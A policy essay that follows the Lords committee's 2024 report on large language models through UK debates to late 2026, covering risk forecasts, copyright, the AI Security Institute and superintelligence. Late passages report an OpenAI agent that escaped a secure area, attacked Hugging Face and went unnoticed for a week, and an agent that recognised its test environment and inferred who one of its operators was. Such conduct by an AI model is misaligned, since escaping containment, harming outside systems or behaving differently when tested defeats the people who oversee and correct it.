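The evidence that the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee cited suggests a lower figure. In some surveys, people in the industry gave a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2035, and in others respondents thought it unlikely. The report's existential scenario involves systems that "vastly exceed our understanding", so the chance of disaster by then should be well below 10 per cent. The members may have meant only that disaster very probably would not happen. The UK government's *PHIA common analytical standards* require intelligence analysts to explain any wording from outside the scale. That rule does not bind a parliamentary committee, but a sentence of explanation would have removed the doubt.

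The intelligence guidance also separates the likelihood of an event from confidence in the estimate. Analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, depending on their information, the rigour of their analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They can therefore judge an event improbable but have low confidence in that judgement. The committee gave no such rating, although it called the threat model for existential risk "highly disputed" and had found no agreed warning signs for catastrophe. It also saw a "realistic possibility" of unexpected, game-changing leaps in what models could do, which on the intelligence scale means a chance of 40 to just under 50 per cent. These findings suggest low confidence in a ten-year forecast. Saying so would have answered much of Strasburger's objection without changing the committee's estimate of the risk.

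### Stowell's defence

Stowell had opened the debate, so she was defending the committee's general approach, not replying to Strasburger. She told peers they could not "let fear dominate the conversation" and that "the greatest danger lies in failing to seize the opportunities". She cited an estimate that France had spent €7.2 billion on AI since 2018, 60 per cent more than the UK. Labour had also just cancelled a planned supercomputer in Edinburgh. She said a country that focused "solely on managing risks" would fall behind.

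None of the speakers wanted the government to do that. Taken literally, her ranking of dangers is also hard to defend, since Britain could recover from missing an industry but not from extinction. She could have argued more plausibly that British ministers have considerable influence over growth at home and much less over the most powerful models, which companies mostly build elsewhere. Knight came closer to this argument when he asked whether the UK had "already missed the boat" on frontier LLMs and should build on other people's models. But a country that builds on imported models still has reason to test them.

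She was more concerned about severe risks in her speech than that line suggests. She wanted better early warning indicators for biological attacks, destructive cyber weapons and failures of critical infrastructure. This had been one of the committee's most urgent requests, and it is the best evidence against the charge that members were complacent. She thought the need was growing as developers learned to build autonomous agents, which would let AI "direct itself".

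But she also said that the committee's overall assessment "looks sound". She said that in the months since publication, models had made huge advances in mathematics and reasoning and had become better at working autonomously. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, said developers were relying less on ever-larger training datasets and more on getting models to reason in steps as they answered. Russell had told the committee that long-term planning was the biggest thing LLMs lacked. Progress in that direction was a good reason to review the ten-year forecast, though it did not prove the forecast wrong.

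Stowell defended mandatory safety tests as long as they were proportionate, and gave the pace of progress in Chinese LLMs as a reason to have them. She said that setting the threshold too low would catch too many businesses and discourage new companies, so she asked for an assurance that tests would apply only to "the largest and riskiest models". The largest models are not always the riskiest. The committee had considered using size, computing power, cost and capability to decide which models to test, and found that none was a perfect guide. It thought capability was probably the most important measure and the hardest to apply.

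### Vallance's answer

Lord Vallance of Balham, a DSIT minister and former Government Chief Scientific Adviser, told Strasburger and Griffiths that experts hotly debated the existential threat. Yann LeCun of Meta called fears of a threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous", while Hinton thought it was time to confront the danger. Vallance cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as someone with a balanced view, who was optimistic about AI but wanted a "middle way" for managing it.

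LeCun and Hinton disagree about whether the danger is real, while Hassabis, as Vallance described his view, favours a middle way of managing the technology. That is a policy, not a midpoint between their positions. Disagreement among experts is a reason to be less sure of any estimate of a risk, including a low one, and does not make the risk small.

Strasburger asked what the government was doing to reduce the risk of losing control. Vallance pointed to a central AI risk function, a group of policymakers and experts who would monitor, assess and prepare for risks. He said that "in the long term" this work had to include whether "autonomous harm" would emerge, when, and with what effects. He did not promise the published warning indicators the committee had wanted. He was also more willing to put the question off than Michelle Donelan had been in February, when she told the committee that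 nobody knew when the risks would arrive.

Vallance went further on legislation than the Conservatives, who had said only that some binding measures would be needed eventually. Labour was committed to binding requirements for the "handful of companies" developing the most advanced models. The law would build on the voluntary commitments companies had made at the Bletchley and Seoul summits and put the AI Safety Institute on a statutory footing. It would deal with "systems that are coming tomorrow", leaving particular uses of AI to existing regulators. Vallance said business leaders had told the government that they lacked certainty and that some guidelines were important. Carolina Sanchez of Cambridge Consultants had made a similar argument in February.

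Kamall, a Conservative member of the committee, had asked what the government thought about mandatory safety tests. Vallance replied that the voluntary model, which made large companies want to come to the Institute, was "the correct one". He had some evidence for this, as the Institute had that same week published a detailed report on its pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Institute also had access to models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But the committee had been worried about companies that were unwilling to cooperate, and these examples did not show that the voluntary model would work for them.

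Testing would be unlikely to stay voluntary under the law that Vallance described. Baroness Healy of Primrose Hill, a Labour member of the committee, had told the House that the promised legislation would make companies' existing agreements with the government legally binding, and those agreements included access for safety testing.

Vallance may have meant that voluntary testing was right for current models and would become compulsory for later ones. He may also have wanted the law to require other things, such as sharing information, while keeping testing voluntary. Hansard records no explanation from him.

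On either interpretation, the committee had asked for more than Vallance offered. He did not mention the powers it had proposed to suspend or recall a model, or to order websites to take down dangerous open models. Without such powers, the Institute could find a dangerous capability and warn the developer, but the developer could still release the model.

Stowell did not press him on this in her closing speech. She welcomed the extensive consultation he had promised on the bill and said it was better to get regulation right than to rush it.

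## Copyright, the safety institute and superintelligence, 2025 to 2026

### The copyright opt-out

On 17 December 2024, less than four weeks after the Lords debate, ministers opened a consultation that favoured an opt-out system for AI training, the kind of copyright rule that news publishers had opposed during the inquiry. They also wanted developers to be more open about what they had used. The committee had not chosen between opt-in and opt-out systems, so the plan did not directly contradict its report. But the committee had said that developers should not profit from other people's work without permission, and an opt-out system assumes permission unless the rights holder objects.

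In 2025 the argument over copyright continued in debates on the Data (Use and Access) Bill. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer and film director, repeatedly persuaded the Lords to support requiring developers to be more open about the works they trained on, and the Commons repeatedly refused. Parliament passed the Act in June without this requirement. It instead required ministers to publish a report on copyright and AI, with an economic assessment, within nine months.

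The committee, now chaired by Baroness Keeley, published a new report on AI and copyright on 6 March 2026. The government published its own report that month, and ministers announced on 18 March that an opt-out was no longer their preferred option. Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the House of Commons culture committee, wrote in her letter *AI and copyright* (2026) that many people in the creative industries were relieved. The Lords committee's report came out only twelve days before the announcement, so it had little time to change the government's mind.

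Rightsholders had stopped a rule they disliked but had gained no new rights. *Protect creators' rights*, a petition by Phelan with more than 10,000 signatures, called for a legal duty to disclose training data. The government replied on 27 August that it was considering the idea, but would not change copyright law unless it was confident that the changes were workable and supported the creative industries, the AI sector and the wider economy. That test is hard to meet because the two industries disagree about what would help them.

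Keeley (2026) was still asking for action that month in *Why Andy Burnham needs to offer the music industry protections against AI*, addressed to the new prime minister, who had broken up DSIT over the summer. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reported that peers had questioned the break-up in July. By October Dinenage did not know which minister was responsible for AI and copyright. She also asked when the government would open the consultation it had planned for the summer on digital replicas (AI imitations of a person's voice or appearance). Her question about help for smaller creators with collective licensing was similar to one Baroness Stowell had asked Viscount Camrose in May 2024.

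The courts have also not settled whether training a model on protected works in the UK infringes copyright. Getty Images lost most of its case against Stability AI in the High Court in November 2025 and went to the Court of Appeal a year later, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. Getty had dropped its main claim about training during the trial because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain, so the case leaves the question open. The committee had warned ministers in 2024 against waiting for judges to answer it.

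### Growth, security and the missing bill

The government adopted the more positive vision of AI that the committee had wanted. In January 2025 it published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, in which the technology investor Matt Clifford made 50 recommendations on computing power, skills and the use of AI. In February 2026 a minister told the Lords that the government had met 38 of its 50 commitments under the plan, according to Westminster Brief. The government had also set up a Sovereign AI Unit with about £500 million for British start-ups. Labour had its own reasons for pursuing growth, so these steps do not show that the committee persuaded it.

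Competition remained a weak point. In a Lords debate on 8 January 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026), Kidron said British AI companies kept telling her that American firms dominated discussions about the sovereign fund. She thought important public services were too tied to American suppliers to credibly leave them. Lord Leong, answering for the government, said it wanted resilience and strategic advantage, "not total self-reliance".

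In February 2025 ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. They said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The narrower remit went against the committee's request for ways of measuring bias and other social harms, though it looks like the retreat from safety that some critics of the Bletchley summit had wanted.

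Loss of control stayed within the AI Safety Institute's remit after the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. In a letter to Parliament that year, Peter Kyle, then Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, cited the International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, on the possibility that risks would come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, still complained in January 2026 that the new name confused safety with security.

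By then the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models and was distributing up to £15 million for research on keeping AI controllable. In April it described an experiment in which its staff placed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in an isolated testing environment. The Institute reported that, despite the staff's initial precautions, the agent identified the Institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was. This is a problem for testing, because a model that can recognise a test might behave differently in one.

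The law on frontier AI that Lord Vallance had described in November 2024 did not appear. On 26 January 2026 Clement-Jones pointed out that ministers had published neither a consultation nor a draft, as Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI Debate* records. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, the minister, replied that existing regulators were already acting and that she would not speculate about legislation. Leong had said that a single AI bill could hardly cover everything, but Labour had promised a much narrower law, for a handful of developers. Lord Colgrain, a Conservative, objected that companies had to prepare for rules they had not seen.

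The case for voluntary testing also weakened. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the Institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The committee had thought it naïve to rely on promises of early access from Anthropic and other companies. Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that in October the government tabled a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

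The clause would provide part of what the Lords committee had recommended in 2024. On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in the UK's safeguards, including the lack of statutory access to models, compulsory incident reporting and a power to stop dangerous systems. MPs were now making much the same case as the Lords committee. The government decided to seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

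Ministers had moved towards the Lords committee's position on investment and rhetoric, but had not enacted the compulsory tests it wanted. By September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, had made almost the opposite complaint to the Lords committee's in 2024. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), it found that the government had focused on the growth benefits of AI. It acknowledged important steps on national security but wanted more protection against discrimination and loss of privacy. It also objected that powerful developers could pass liability to the organisations using their systems, a problem the government had described in its response of April 2024.

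### Superintelligence returns to the Lords

Peers held three discussions in January 2026 about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, opened the debate on 8 January by quoting the head of MI5, who had warned of AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked a question about regulation on 26 January and led a debate on an international moratorium on 29 January.

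ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, was involved in both debates. It helped Fairfax prepare his speech and supported Hunt and Baroness Foster of Aghadrumsee, and Baroness Ritchie of Downpatrick used its briefings. All four disclosed this. ControlAI's involvement may help explain why so many speakers quoted the same warnings from AI executives. Baroness Cass dropped some of hers because colleagues had already used them. The number of worried peers is therefore weaker evidence than if each had come to the subject independently, though the executives did give the warnings.

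Hunt argued on 29 January that companies were racing because each feared its competitors, so only an agreement could slow them all. In the transcript published by Parallel Parliament (2026), he pointed out that governments had agreed to cut nuclear weapons during the Cold War and had later banned chemical weapons. He also noted that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said he would favour a pause if every other company and country joined. Clement-Jones cited the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer and said every country had signed it within two years, but universal ratification took until 2009. The comparison is also limited because chemical companies could sell substitutes, whereas a company trying to build superintelligence has no obvious harmless alternative.

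Lord Strasburger called a moratorium and binding international rules "our only hope". In 2024 he had accepted that the chance of an existential disaster was small, but he now quoted expert estimates of 5 to 20 per cent and said they were "not even near zero".

Most opponents accepted the danger but doubted that a moratorium would work. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought one highly desirable but impossible in the short term because President Trump would not regulate AI. After talking to colleagues at the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Lord Tarassenko concluded that nobody could enforce a moratorium. He wanted ministers to consult on a law requiring companies to open their models for testing. Lord Patel preferred national rules and cooperation with countries that had already begun to regulate.

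Lord Markham, for the Conservatives, argued that superintelligence would be easier to hide than a nuclear weapons programme. He feared that a "one-sided moratorium" would let North Korea or al-Qaeda develop it first. Hunt had proposed an international agreement, but Markham's concern would remain if some countries secretly broke it. Lord Goldsmith of Richmond Park had partly answered this concern on 8 January, when he pointed out that the most advanced AI depends on scarce chip-making machines and enormous data centres, which governments could monitor. These requirements make al-Qaeda an unlikely competitor for now, but monitoring would become harder if developers learned to build such systems with much less computing power.

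Markham also assumed that the first to build superintelligence would win. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, published by the defence research institute RUSI, the former defence secretary Lord Browne argued that no state has an interest in a technology that nobody can control. If he is right, winning the race brings no advantage and rival governments have a common reason to stop. A moratorium would be much easier to negotiate if governments agreed with him, because any government that thought the winner could control the system would have a strong reason to cheat.

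Lloyd did not say whether the government would pursue a moratorium. She described the Institute's research and said being a leader in AI would "keep us safest of all". Clement-Jones had already objected that ministers were regulating the uses of AI and neglecting its development, and that this approach would fail once a system was more intelligent than its regulator. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute had made a milder version of this argument to the committee in 2023.

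### Harding, Stowell and The Spectator

Baroness Harding of Winscombe sat on the committee that called existential fears exaggerated, and in February 2024 she suggested that some AI risks might be 50 years away. On 8 January 2026 she spoke of "very real fears" that advanced AI could get out of control.

Harding proposed a commission like the one the philosopher Mary Warnock led on human fertilisation and embryology from 1982 to 1984. Warnock's committee recommended a 14-day limit for research on human embryos at a time when scientists could keep them alive for only a couple of days. Harding thought the AI Security Institute was studying models' behaviour but nobody was deciding what they should do. She repeated the proposal on 26 January, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). Lloyd replied that the Institute already worked with others on the implications for society.

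Harding had grown more concerned, but her remedy was consistent with her earlier views. In 2023 she had complained that Ian Hogarth's advisory board had no ethicist, and she did not call for a moratorium in 2026. Her model has two practical weaknesses. Parliament did not pass a law based on Warnock's report until 1990, eight years after the inquiry began, but Fairfax feared there might be only five years to act. British law could bind British embryo researchers, whereas American and Chinese companies build most of the leading AI models.

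Stowell did not speak in any of the three January exchanges.

The Spectator's *Can superintelligent AI be regulated?*, a column published on 31 January 2026, mocked the peers for "Caligula syndrome", after the Roman emperor who declared war on Neptune. The columnist contrasted about £2 billion of British spending on the action plan over four years with a reported $48 billion of Chinese investment in one year. The columnist expected superintelligence to arrive and thought that regulation could not stop it, even if Britain, China and America acted together. The column also praised Harding's proposal and nominated Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, for Warnock's role. The columnist's own solution was for AI systems to regulate one another voluntarily, which assumes that they would want to keep the peace.

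### From a campaign to government policy

By July, more than 125 parliamentarians supported ControlAI's campaign to have superintelligence recognised as a security threat (Ahmed, 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*). On 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban the development and use of superintelligence in the UK. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Andy Burnham to support it, but the government said it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake argued for binding rules in the Commons in October (Mansfield, 2026, *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*).

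Ministers were unsure how far to regulate AI. Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, told MPs in September that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described the government as struggling to agree on which risks its rules should address.

Burnham took a firmer position on 30 November, telling senior MPs that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement and that "humans must always retain control" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He wanted countries to agree on four things during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public good. He also cited £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI and for cyber defence, on top of an earlier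 £200 million.

His plan is weaker than Sobel's because it would let companies keep working towards superintelligence as long as people stayed in control of it. But it differs greatly from the committee's advice in 2024 that existential fears "must not distract policymakers".

### Testing the forecasts

The committee's three-year forecasts run until February 2027. Chris Anley of NCC Group had told the committee that cyberattackers were becoming more efficient rather than much more capable. By April 2026 ministers saw a larger increase in capability. Kendall and Jarvis (2026), in *AI cyber threats*, told business leaders that new models could do work "that previously required rare expertise". Quinn reported that the Institute had found AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every four months.

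Much of this evidence came from tests of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that performed significantly better than its predecessors in multi-step simulated attacks. According to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, the Institute stressed that it had run the tests under controlled conditions, giving the model explicit instructions and access. Real attacks followed, and *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reports that Burnham told MPs the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The rise seems too sudden to result only from victims becoming better at recognising AI's role. Burnham also suspected that attackers had used AI against the Department for Work and Pensions, though investigators had not finished their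 work.

The committee rated the likely impact of such crimes as minor to moderate. Without figures for the damage, nobody can say whether that rating was too low. Burnham did not describe any harm close to the committee's threshold for a catastrophe. The committee judged that a catastrophe was "not likely within three years", and with about two months of that period left, this appears correct so far.

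A quiet period is only weak evidence that the risk was low, however. Suppose that one forecaster gave a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe within three years and another gave 20 per cent. The first therefore gave a 98 per cent chance of no catastrophe and the second 80 per cent. If three years pass without one, someone who began by thinking the forecasters equally credible should put the odds at only about 55 to 45 in favour of the lower estimate. The test is even less useful for human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it.

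In July OpenAI revealed that an agent it was testing had escaped from a secure area and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Ahmed wrote that the agent had reportedly been outside for a week before OpenAI noticed. This was a limited loss of control, which Hugging Face detected and contained. In a September letter published by UK Parliament, the MP Chi Onwurah asked the government what companies had to report after such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

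Those questions are also relevant to the warning indicators the committee requested. The closest equivalent is the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public analysis of two years of tests. A trend becomes a warning indicator only when somebody has decided what level should prompt action, and the first of the ten gaps MPs identified in November 2026 was the lack of a definition of harms and acceptable risks. Burnham has asked the Institute to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting.

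Stuart Russell had found long-term planning missing from LLMs. One way to measure progress in it is by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks an AI agent can complete. In March 2025 METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, found that the best agents succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person about an hour, and that this task length had been doubling roughly every seven months. The Mythos tests and the OpenAI escape suggest that agents can now pursue a goal through many steps on computer networks. This is part of the ability Russell described, though he was also thinking of robots, about which these results show little.

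The committee foresaw a "realistic possibility" of game-changing leaps, and events in 2026 have supported that forecast better than the committee's reassurances. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, the Institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models. They thought, though with great uncertainty, that capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

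In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could threaten human survival within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Intelligence analysts would read the committee's ten-year forecast, which runs to 2034, as compatible with that warning, although the committee's summary had dismissed such concerns as exaggerated.
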